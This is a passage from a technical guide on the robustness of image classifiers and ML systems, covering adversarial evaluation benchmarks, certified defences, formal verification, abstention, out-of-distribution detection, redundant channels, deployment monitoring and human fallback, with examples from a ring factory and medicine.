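### Why weak tests made defences look sound

An attack is a search for an input that fools the model. If the search finds nothing, either the model is robust or the search was poor. Many early evaluations stopped the search too soon or used a single method, and others used a method that the defence happened to disable. For example, if a program rounds every pixel value before passing it to the model, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so step 2 gives the search no direction. The inputs that fool the model still exist, and an attacker can find them by estimating the effect of rounding or by trying changes without computing any directions.

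Carlini and colleagues responded in 2019 with a checklist for evaluations. The checklist includes adapting the attack to the defence, using several different attacks and confirming that each search has converged, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). AutoAttack puts part of this advice into a standard program that runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two follow the direction of rising loss, one looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and one tries random changes without needing the model's internals. An image counts as correct only if the model withstands all four. AutoAttack has been tested on more than 50 models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

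RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models on fixed datasets, with fixed limits on how much an attack can change each image and AutoAttack as the common test. It reports clean accuracy (on unaltered images) and robust accuracy (the share of images a model still classifies correctly under attack). It accepts only models with non-random outputs and usable gradients, because its standard attacks would give misleading results on others. Of the 98 published models on its main CIFAR-10 list, four have robust accuracy below 2%. An ordinarily trained network on the same list scores 0%.

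AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, because it does not adapt to each defence. One model on the CIFAR-10 list fell from 18.5% to 7.4% robust accuracy after a longer search, and another fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when testers reused adversarial examples from a related model. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit that later attacks may lower. A contract or safety case should specify the attack, the number of search steps and whether testers tried to adapt the attack to the defence. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft requires none of this. It suggests measuring the error rate at a fixed maximum perturbation, and one of the methods it lists takes only a single step.

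### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on defences usually report the clean accuracy of the defended model but not that of the same network without the defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplies this comparison for all 186 defended models in four RobustBench rankings. The table gives averages. The loss in clean accuracy is the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture minus that of the defended model.

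| Dataset and size limit | Models | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Cost, all matches (points) | Cost, exact matches only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

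The average loss in clean accuracy ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points, but the top figure is unreliable. Bunzel found no published accuracy for some architectures and used a related network instead in 94 of 184 matches. For the large network WideResNet-70-16, the substitute is WideResNet-40-8, which has a clean accuracy of 95.34% on CIFAR-10. VanillaBench also uses that figure as the baseline for CIFAR-100, apparently by mistake, since a similar network in the same benchmark reaches only 80.75% there. As a result, the top CIFAR-100 model shows a loss of 20.2 points, when a baseline of 80.75% would give 5.6. The 14.0 points from exact matches is a better estimate for CIFAR-100, although it is based on only ten models.

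Comparisons between defended and ordinary networks are approximate even when the architectures match exactly. VanillaBench uses 96.0% as the CIFAR-10 accuracy of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, while RobustBench lists 94.78% for the same architecture. Many defended models also trained on millions of generated images that the ordinary networks did not have. With those images, the ordinary networks might have scored higher, and the measured loss of accuracy from defending a model would have been larger.

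Averages over models published since 2018 are of little use in identifying the best choice today. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench has since lowered that model's robust accuracy to 73.10% after an adapted attack, and now ranks a model by Bartoldson and colleagues first, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists that model first. Bunzel notes that the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024, so the record may have stood this long partly because fewer people submit models. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the earlier record by 11.4 points with a large vision transformer and a very large set of web images.

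Whether a defence justifies the loss of accuracy on clean inputs depends on how often attacks occur. RobustBench's ordinarily trained network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The leading defended model makes fewer total errors than this network when more than about 1.5% of inputs are adversarial. For an adversarially trained model from 2018, with 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy, the break-even point is about 15%. These figures treat all errors as equally harmful. A website might accept many wrongly blocked holiday photographs to stop one banned image, so it should give more weight to missing a banned image than to blocking a harmless one.

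### Whether the trade-off is inherent

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises several explanations for the loss of clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues showed that for some data no classifier can be both as accurate as possible and robust. A simplified version of their argument uses two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Another 100 features each equal 0.3·y plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each is a weak clue, but their sum has the right sign in 99.9% of cases. An attacker who may move every feature by 0.6 can turn each 0.3·y into −0.3·y, and the sum is then right in only 0.1% of cases. The attacker cannot change the sign of the first feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. This is 4.9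 points less accurate than using the sum when there is no attack. More training data would not help, because the weak features do predict the class and are easy to alter.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that real images also contain features that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse. If they are right, a model has to give up some useful information to become robust, but this does not show how much of the measured loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

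Limited training data explains part of the shortfall in clean and robust accuracy. RobustBench lists two versions of the same network, WideResNet-70-16, from a 2020 paper. The version trained without extra data has 85.29% clean accuracy and 57.14% robust accuracy. With extra data, these rise to 91.10% and 65.87%, so the first version had not reached an inherent limit.

Another possible cause is the definition of robustness. Standard adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer everywhere within ε, even where the object has become something else. A model that learns to ignore those changes may also ignore real differences between classes. In 2022, Pang and colleagues proposed a looser definition to avoid this, but its effect on the leaderboard is small. With the same architecture and a million generated images, their model has 89.01% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy, compared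 with 88.54% and 64.20% for an earlier method. Bartoldson and colleagues give better evidence that the definition matters. If about 10% of the attacked images no longer match their labels, then roughly 10 of the 26 points between the best robust accuracy and 100% are due to the test.

Combining models also recovers some of the lost clean accuracy. According to RobustBench, the top model on CIFAR-100 has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, which combines a defended classifier with a more accurate undefended one, reaches 83.08% and 41.80%. It gains nearly 8 points of clean accuracy and loses less than 1 point of robust accuracy, though some of the gain comes from extra training data.

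Much of the loss of clean accuracy in published results is therefore avoidable, but probably not all of it. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will rise slowly with more computing and level off near 90%. A team should expect to lose some clean accuracy and should measure the loss by training the same network on the same data with and without the defence.

### Randomised smoothing

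A certificate guarantees that no change to the input within a stated range can alter the output, so a better attack cannot invalidate it. Randomised smoothing provides certificates for almost any classifier, however large. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the most common class has probability p under this noise. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the answer stays the same for every change with a Euclidean size below

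R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The proof considers the least favourable way in which the base classifier could divide up the space of inputs, which is a flat boundary between two classes. In that case, moving the input by a distance r lowers the probability of the top class from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). The class keeps its majority while this value stays above one half, which is true for every r below R.

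With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. In a CIFAR-10 image, a change of this size, spread evenly, shifts every value by about 5 of the 255 steps. Changes of up to 8/255 per value can exceed the radius, because they can reach a Euclidean distance of 1.74. An ImageNet photograph usually has about 150,000 values, so the same radius allows an even change of less than one step in each.

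The exact value of p is unknown, so the program estimates it from samples and uses a lower bound. If 990 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 97.6%, and the radius shrinks to 0.99. With 99,000 of 100,000 copies, the radius is about 1.15, but the classifier has to run 100,000 times for one image. At this confidence level, the certificate also has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

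More noise can increase the radius, but it also hides detail. If the classifier's top class has a probability of 0.999 at σ = 0.25 and 0.8 at σ = 1, quadrupling the noise increases the radius only from 0.77 to 0.84. Developers usually train the classifier on noisy images to keep the top class's probability high.

A system can compute the radius for each input it receives and hand inputs with a small radius to a person. If an image has a radius of 1.16 and an attacker can change images by at most 1, the system would have given the same answer for the image as it was before any attack.

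### Formal verification

In formal verification, a team treats a trained network as a mathematical function and tries to prove a statement about it. The ISO/IEC standard on formal methods, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), describes three steps: the team defines the network as a mathematical model, states the requirement in mathematical form, and runs a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

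Many tools work by computing limits on the output of each layer. Take a tiny network with one input x between 0.4 and 0.6. It computes

h₁ = max(0, x − 0.5), h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − x) and output = 1 − h₁ − h₂.

The output must stay above 0.85. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 0.1, so the tool calculates that the output lies between 0.8 and 1. These bounds are too loose to prove the requirement because they allow h₁ and h₂ to both be 0.1 at once, which is impossible. The tool therefore splits the range of x in half. For x from 0.4 to 0.5, h₁ is 0 and the output is at least 0.9, and the same bound holds in the other half, where h₂ is 0. This proves the requirement for every x in the range without testing individual values. In a large network, the number of splits can grow exponentially, and the tool may run out of time.

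ISO/IEC's standard covers the same four properties as the 2025 draft, from stability to reachability. It describes solvers, reachability analysis, model checking and methods that compute limits, as in the example above, and discusses which suit each of four types of network. Most current networks are of the type built from straight-line pieces, like the tiny one above. Transformers are harder to verify because their attention layers multiply parts of the input together. Most proofs are local, because proofs that cover every valid input are practical mainly where each input has a clear meaning and range, as in an aircraft collision-warning system.

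The size of network that tools can handle depends on the question. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 sets of problems with 3,618 questions in total. Under the general rule, the team that proposed a set could allow at most six hours for all its questions combined.

| Network in the competition | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
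|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers for small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the networks entered, and a tool can fail to answer a question about any of them. VGG-16 had only 18 questions, against 200 for the CIFAR-100 classifiers. All of the networks are much smaller than current large language models. A builder with a small controller and a few sensor inputs has a good chance of getting a useful proof. A builder with a large image model should first try a tool on a few typical images.

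Networks that are easy to verify are often less accurate. RobustBench lists one with 44.73% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its developers proved that no change within 8/255 can cause an error on 32.24% of the test images, and AutoAttack leaves 32.64% correct. The true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are only 0.4 percentage points apart. The leading model keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack but has no proven lower bound. It is probably much more robust, but a better attack could reduce its figure.

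### What a certificate leaves out

A classifier can receive a certificate for a wrong answer, and the constant classifier from the first section would receive one for every image. Developers should therefore report certified accuracy, which counts an image only if the answer is correct and the certificate covers the required range.

The proof may also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round every result. Ladner and colleagues warn that an input very close to a boundary can produce different answers on different hardware or software. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated limits, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to be exactly within the limits.

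Verification tools can have bugs too. The competition gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and one set of problems exists only to catch tools that report false proofs. Some tools report a property as proved on weaker evidence. SobolBox, for example, bases such results on sampling, and its developer describes them as "high-confidence but unsound". A team that needs a proof should check what the tool guarantees and confirm important results with a second tool.

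Most importantly, a certificate covers only the changes its formula describes, and an attacker can make others. Fraudsters and malware authors, for instance, alter transactions and program files, where a limit on pixel changes is meaningless. In the deposit machine, suppose a sticker covers a tenth of a 3,072-value image and changes each value under it by 0.5. The Euclidean size of that change is about 8.8, more than seven times the certified radius of 1.16. Stickers are easy to get, and the machine's weight sensor would be a better defence against this attack than the certificate.

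## Building a system that tolerates model errors

A system can meet a requirement that its model alone does not if other parts catch enough of the model's errors, as the weight sensor does in the deposit machine. In the ring factory, the classifier trained without augmentation finds 91 of the day's 100 defective rings under the worst permitted blur, and the customer accepts at most six misses. Suppose it also rejects 100 good rings. The inspectors can recheck 500 rings a day, so after the 191 rejected rings they have time for about 300 more. The system could send them the 300 passed rings with the lowest confidence. If five of the nine missed defects are among these, four remain, which is within the customer's limit.

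### The path of one input

Suppose a ring with a faint 2.3 mm scratch reaches the camera.

1. **Input checks.** A program confirms that the image file is complete and new, and that the light and blur are within the required ranges. If a check fails, the belt stops.
2. **Model.** The classifier gives a probability of 0.3 that the ring is defective.
3. **Out-of-distribution score.** A second program measures how closely the image resembles the training images. This one looks familiar.
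4. **Decision.** The system rejects rings with a probability of at least 0.5 and passes those below 0.05. In between, it abstains, which means that it gives no answer of its own.
5. **Fallback.** An inspector measures the scratch and removes the ring.

The input checks catch faults that later scores cannot reveal. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists frozen frames and delayed data among the faults that arise before a model receives its input. If a camera froze on a sharp picture of a good ring, the classifier would pass every ring with high confidence, and the picture would look familiar. Comparing each image with the one before it would expose the fault.

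### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. To measure the mismatch, testers sort the predictions into B groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where group b contains n_b of the n predictions. Suppose 800 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and another 200 have 70% and 60%. The error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 6 percentage points.

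Temperature scaling is the most common correction. It divides the model's raw outputs z by a number T before turning them into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j/T) / Σ_k exp(z_k/T).

Developers choose T using labelled validation data. With two classes and raw outputs of 4 and 0, the confidence is 98% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 2. *Calibrated Abstention for Reliable TCR–pMHC Binding Prediction under Epitope Shift* (2026) applies temperature scaling to a model that predicts which immune receptors bind to which protein fragments. Scaling cut the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.068 and hardly changed how well the model ranked the candidates.

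Better calibration therefore does little to improve the choice of cases to hand over. With two classes, temperature scaling lowers every confidence but keeps the order, so the 300 least confident rings stay the same. With more classes, the order can change slightly. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) tested three networks on CIFAR-100 and found that scaling improved calibration but left the quality of abstention almost unchanged. A deep ensemble, which averaged the outputs of five separately trained networks, improved abstention most, because averaging can move a doubtful case below a clear one. Calibration still matters when someone uses the probability itself, for example to weigh the harm of a missed disease against the burden of another scan.

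### Accepting some cases and abstaining on others

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence score reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those cases. The table shows both for a hypothetical classifier that is 90% accurate under normal conditions and 80% accurate under distribution shift.

| Share of cases accepted (%) | Error rate, normal (%) | Lowest possible error rate, normal (%) | Error rate under shift (%) |
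|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 95 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| 90 | 6.0 | 0 | 17.0 |
| 80 | 3.5 | 0 | 15.0 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 0 | 11.0 |

The third column assumes a score that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. With overall accuracy a and coverage c, the accuracy among accepted cases is 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c otherwise. Real scores do worse, partly because some cases are ambiguous even to experts.

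Under normal conditions, this classifier can answer about 85% of cases while keeping its error rate below 5%. Under the shift, it cannot stay below 5% even when it answers only 60%. Rabanser and Papernot found the same tendency on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on the WILDS tumour images from a new hospital, where the gap between the error rate and the best possible one widened. Teams often most need a model to abstain when it has become overconfident, but abstention is least effective in that situation.

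The data used to set the threshold matter a great deal. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) describes a model that predicts how readily molecules dissolve in fat and gives a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. When the researchers set the width of the ranges using molecules with familiar structures, the ranges contained the true value for only 84.1% of test molecules with new structures. When they instead used other molecules with new structures, the same model's ranges contained the true value for 90.4% of the same test molecules. A hospital should likewise set its threshold using data from its own patients.

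Stricter rules for choosing the threshold reduce the risk but leave more cases unanswered. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports tests of two language models under shift, with a target error rate of at most 10%. With a simple rule, the models answered 54% and 74% of inputs, with error rates of 24.5% and 12.1%. With a rule that included a safety margin for sampling error, they answered 38% and 56%, with error rates of 6.4% and 4.8%. Even with the stricter rule, one model missed the target in 5 of 27 tests and the other in 3 of 27.

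A very low error rate at low coverage may also be luck. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting error rates based on fewer than 50 accepted cases. Even with no errors in 50 cases, the true rate could be almost 6% at 95% confidence.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier's probabilities add up to 1 over the classes it was trained on, so one trained to separate good rings from defective ones has to label a stray bolt on the belt as one or the other, possibly with high confidence. An out-of-distribution detector scores each input by how similar it is to the training data, and the system rejects inputs that score below a threshold.

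*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tests whether a more accurate classifier is also a better basis for detecting unfamiliar images. The study used 56 versions of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet by different methods. It combined each version with 21 detectors and eight sets of unfamiliar images, such as objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories, textures and handwritten digits. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

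Detection improved with accuracy only up to the ordinary network's accuracy of 76.19%. The rank correlation was 0.38 below that level, where most of the models had undergone adversarial training, and −0.08 above it. The AugMix model had 77.63% accuracy and an average AUROC of 89.72%, while the CutMix model was more accurate, at 78.62%, but had an AUROC of only 79.65%. Krumpl and colleagues found that methods such as CutMix compress the network's features, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Above the ordinary network's accuracy, detection declines too little on average to justify choosing a less accurate model, but a team that changes its training method has to test the detector again.

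The study also shows why the ring camera needs two scores. The table gives AUROC in percent for three detectors.

| Basis of the score | Right answers against wrong answers | Familiar images classified correctly, against unfamiliar ones | Familiar images classified wrongly, against unfamiliar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
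| Feature statistics from many layers (GRAM) | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

The highest class probability is the best of the three at finding mistakes on familiar images, but it often does not distinguish those images from unfamiliar ones. GRAM detects unfamiliar images equally well whether or not the classifier gets the familiar ones right, but it is useless for finding mistakes. Krumpl and colleagues recommend distances or feature statistics for models trained with newer methods, because detectors tuned to the ordinary network can do badly on others. They mainly studied one architecture, and their unfamiliar images show things the classifier has no category for. Good results on such images do not mean that a detector will detect images from a new scanner, or that the classifier fails on them.

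Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. In the ring factory, this would send 500 ordinary rings a day to the inspectors and use up all their time. With the AugMix model, the detector still accepted an average of 41% of the unfamiliar images at this threshold.

### Redundant channels and common causes

Article 15 of the AI Act accepts redundancy as one way to make a system robust. Suppose two channels each look for obstacles, and the system misses an obstacle only if both fail. If each fails in 1% of cases and the failures are independent, both fail in

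0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of cases.

Now suppose there is fog 2% of the time, and in 30% of those cases it makes both channels fail together. Fog alone then produces a joint failure rate of

0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

Each channel can still have an overall failure rate of 1%. The other 0.4% would occur in clear weather and, if those failures are independent, add less than 0.002% to the joint rate. The joint rate is therefore about 60 times what the independence calculation predicts. Eliminating clear-weather failures in both channels would hardly reduce it. The builder could instead add a third channel that fog does not affect. If that channel fails in 1% of cases, whatever the weather, the joint rate falls to about 0.006%. The system could also detect fog and use the fallback whenever fog appears.

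#### Evidence from networks, programs and sensors

Testing would also take far fewer cases if the channels failed independently. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 independent cases with no failures. With two independent channels, it is enough to show that each fails less than 1% of the time, which takes only about 370 failure-free cases per channel, with the confidence level adjusted for two tests. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, examined whether neural networks are independent enough for this. They trained image classifiers with different data, architectures and starting parameters. Even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation of about 0.60, coincidentally the same as between the two channels in the fog example. Special training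 could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of the same object helped more, though not enough to make them independent. The datasets were small and academic, so the 0.60 figure should not be assumed to hold for other systems.

Independently written programs also tend to fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program independently, and the programs failed together far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the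 specification given to every agent. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the average would have been below one if the programs had failed independently.

Redundancy is therefore worthwhile, but a safety calculation must use the measured joint failure rate. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes calculating the share of the gain expected under independence that voting actually achieves. In the fog example, this share is about 40%. It also matters whether the channels make the same mistake, as *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) points out. If two of three channels give different wrong answers, no answer has a majority and the system can abstain, but if they give the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote.

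An ensemble of five networks that share one camera improves confidence scores, but a dirty lens affects all five. Different kinds of sensor share fewer causes of failure, but fog, heavy rain and snow impair both cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), according to *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) likewise concludes that using different sensor principles can reduce the influence of common factors but not eliminate it. Misalignment between sensors is another shared cause, and each sensor can still appear to work normally, as *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* warns.

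A team can search for common causes by testing all channels on the same inputs, one condition at a time. In the fog example, the channels would fail together in about 30 of 100 foggy cases, but probably in none of 100 randomly chosen cases.

### Monitoring in use

ISO/IEC's 2025 draft requires teams to keep testing a deployed model on current data. These tests need labels, which may arrive late or never, so most teams also watch for other signs of trouble.

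#### Input drift

A drift test compares recent inputs with those from the original validation. For a measurement such as brightness, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_old(v) − F_new(v)|,

where F(v) is the share of images with a brightness of at most v. With 1,000 images in each set, D must exceed about 0.06 to be significant at the 5% level. With 10,000 in each, 0.02 is enough, and a change that small may have no effect on the classifier. A team should therefore set an alarm level by the size of drift that lowers performance in tests, as well as by statistical significance. Repeated testing adds false alarms too. If a program runs 20 independent tests every day at the 5% level, it will raise at least one false alarm on 64% of days.

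Input drift does not always reduce accuracy, and accuracy can fall without it, for example under concept shift.

#### Labels that arrive later

When labels do arrive, a team can monitor the error rate directly. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, build on an alarm rule by Podkopaev and Ramdas. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on the average error in use > upper bound on the original error + tolerance.

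If the original error is at most 5.5% and the tolerance is 3 points, the alarm sounds once the lower bound exceeds 8.5%. The rule uses wider confidence intervals than usual, which hold for all days at once, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. With ordinary intervals, a team that checks a new one every day will eventually get a false alarm by chance.

The average covers the whole period of use, so a long period of few errors delays the alarm. If the error rate is 5% for 100 days and then jumps to 15%, the average takes another 54 days to pass 8.5%, even without sampling error. Restarting the average every month would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

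Labels can also come from unrepresentative cases. The ring factory's inspectors check only rings that the system rejects or hands over, so their records include none of the defective rings that it passed. Checking a random sample of 50 passed rings a day would help little, because only about 2 in 9,800 are defective and inspectors would find one roughly every 100 days. The factory could instead send some rings with known scratches past the camera every morning.

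#### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods estimate accuracy on new data from the model's outputs alone. If a model is 92% accurate on labelled validation data, average thresholded confidence (ATC) finds the confidence level that 92% of its predictions on that data exceed. If only 85% of the following month's predictions exceed that level, ATC estimates that month's accuracy at 85%. Another method uses the rate at which different models agree.

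*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracy, and counted a method as effective if that correlation was above 0.7.

| Test data | ATC | Agreement between models | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
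| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Wildlife, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tumour images, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

A negative value means that the method tended to rank the worse models higher. The methods work well on synthetic corruptions and poorly on many natural shifts. Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence causes the failures on small groups. For example, a model that has learned to associate blond hair with women is confidently wrong about blond men, so its confidence does not reveal the drop in accuracy.

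The benchmark is also easier than monitoring. It checks whether a method can rank different models on one dataset, whereas a hospital needs to know how much its one model's accuracy has fallen. Schirmer and colleagues extend their alarm rule to unlabelled data by using the model's uncertainty in place of its errors, and report reliable detection in their experiments. But their guarantee holds only if uncertainty still separates right answers from wrong ones after the shift. An estimate made without labels can justify collecting some, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model is still accurate.

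### Responding to an alarm

The team should first look for a physical cause, such as a dirty lens, because cleaning a lens is faster than changing the model. While it looks for the cause, it can use the fallback more often. Once it has found the cause, it has three main options.

| Response | When it suits | How it can make matters worse |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | The trouble began with an update to the model | The earlier version brings back old faults or does not fit a new camera or data format |
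| Test-time adaptation | The inputs have changed, but labels are not yet available | The model may lose accuracy under mild changes or fail completely |
| Retraining | The change will last, and the team has new labelled data | The new model may do worse under the old conditions or learn errors in the new labels |

Rollback is quick, but it does not help if the conditions have changed. Retraining can deal with new conditions, but the new model must pass every original test and tests on the new data. If the factory retrained only on images from a month with dim lamps, the classifier might make more errors once the lamps were replaced. Retraining can also create feedback loops if the labels depend on the model's own decisions.

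Test-time adaptation changes the model during use without any labels. Many image networks have normalisation layers, which subtract the average of each feature and divide by its spread, using values from training. The simplest method recalculates these values on each new batch of images. If dim light lowers a feature in every image, the correction removes the change. A second method, Tent, also adjusts a few parameters to reduce the entropy of the predictions,

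H = −Σ_c p(c)·log p(c),

which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class. Tent thus makes the model more confident, and this helps only if most of the confident answers are right.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested both methods and a variant of Tent on CIFAR-10-C. Tent raised average accuracy by 13.3 points and the simple recalculation by 12.2. Under the most severe corruptions, Tent raised average accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4%. But each method lowered accuracy in 6 or 7 of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, mostly slight changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the original model was already at least 90% accurate. A team should therefore switch adaptation off when the model is working well.

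These gains also depend on varied inputs. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that Tent improved accuracy under all 15 corruptions but collapsed when successive inputs were strongly correlated. Such correlation could easily occur in a factory. If a chipped tool scratched 200 rings in a row, recalculating the averages on those rings could make the scratches look normal to the classifier, which might then pass every ring.

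Schirmer and colleagues warn that such collapses often occur silently. Tent reduces uncertainty by design, so a monitor with a fixed uncertainty threshold could record an improvement while accuracy falls. Schirmer and colleagues therefore use stored labelled data to set a new threshold for every adapted model. Resetting the model to its original state at fixed intervals limits the damage, but *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that these resets can come too early or too late and that each one discards what the model has learned. Adaptation also takes time. In more than 750 timed evaluations, *Tempora* (2026) found that the ranking of methods without a time limit did not predict their ranking under time pressure. Schirmer and colleagues sensibly treat adaptation as a temporary measure that extends the life of a model until it needs retraining.

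### Handing over to a person

A person can serve as the fallback only if there is enough time to respond. A ring can wait in a tray until an inspector is free. A warehouse robot moving at 1 metre per second would reach someone 2 metres away in 2 seconds, which is too soon to rely on an operator checking a screen, so it has to stop by itself. Moving vehicles also need a way to stop safely without help. A person's response time includes noticing the alarm, understanding the situation and acting, so a team should measure all of it while people are busy with their usual work.

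Workload depends more on the worst days than on the average day. If the ring system normally abstains on 3% of rings, the inspectors receive 300 extra rings a day. A greasy lens might raise that to 30%, or 3,000 rings, which is six times what they can check. They would have to rush or let the queue grow. The system needs to stop the belt when the queue exceeds a set limit.

The person must also do better than the model on the cases the system hands over, which are harder than average. In the selective prediction table, the classifier makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases under normal conditions. When it abstains on the 100 least confident cases, 54 errors remain among the other 900. The other 46 errors were therefore in the 100 cases it handed over, and it would have been right on 54 of those. A person who gets 70 of the 100 right brings the total down to 84 errors, but one who gets only 50 right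 raises it to 104. High accuracy on ordinary cases does not show how well a person will do on these harder ones, so the team should test people on a sample of handed-over cases with known answers.

Human errors also count towards the system's total. In the blurred ring example, the classifier rejects 91 defective rings and the system hands over five more, so the inspectors see 96. If they wrongly pass 2% of them, about two more defective rings reach the customer. With the four that nobody checked, the total is just within the limit of six. If they wrongly pass 5%, the total is almost nine, and the system fails its requirement even though abstention worked as planned.

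A person is also a redundant channel and can share a common cause of failure with the model. An inspector who looks at the same blurred photograph may miss the same scratch. Examining the ring itself under a good lamp gives the inspector information that the camera did not provide. Hiding the classifier's answer until the inspector has decided would also keep the two judgements more independent.

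## Robustness requirements in medicine

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually has different scanners, patients and routines from the hospitals that supplied the training data. A robustness requirement for such a model should therefore name the sites, patient groups and period it covers. It should also set separate limits on missed disease and false alarms, because they harm patients in different ways.

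Doctors call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value". Specificity is the share of healthy patients that a model correctly classifies as healthy.

### What changes in clinical use

| What changes | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | A clinic replaces its X-ray machine. | Contrast, noise and printed text on the images change. |
| Staining | A laboratory uses more haematoxylin. | Healthy cell nuclei look darker, as cancerous ones often do. |
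| Hospital | A second hospital crops and compresses its images differently. | The model treats the look of an image as a sign of disease. |
| Patient mix | The model moves from hospital wards to an outpatient clinic. | Disease is milder and harder to see. |
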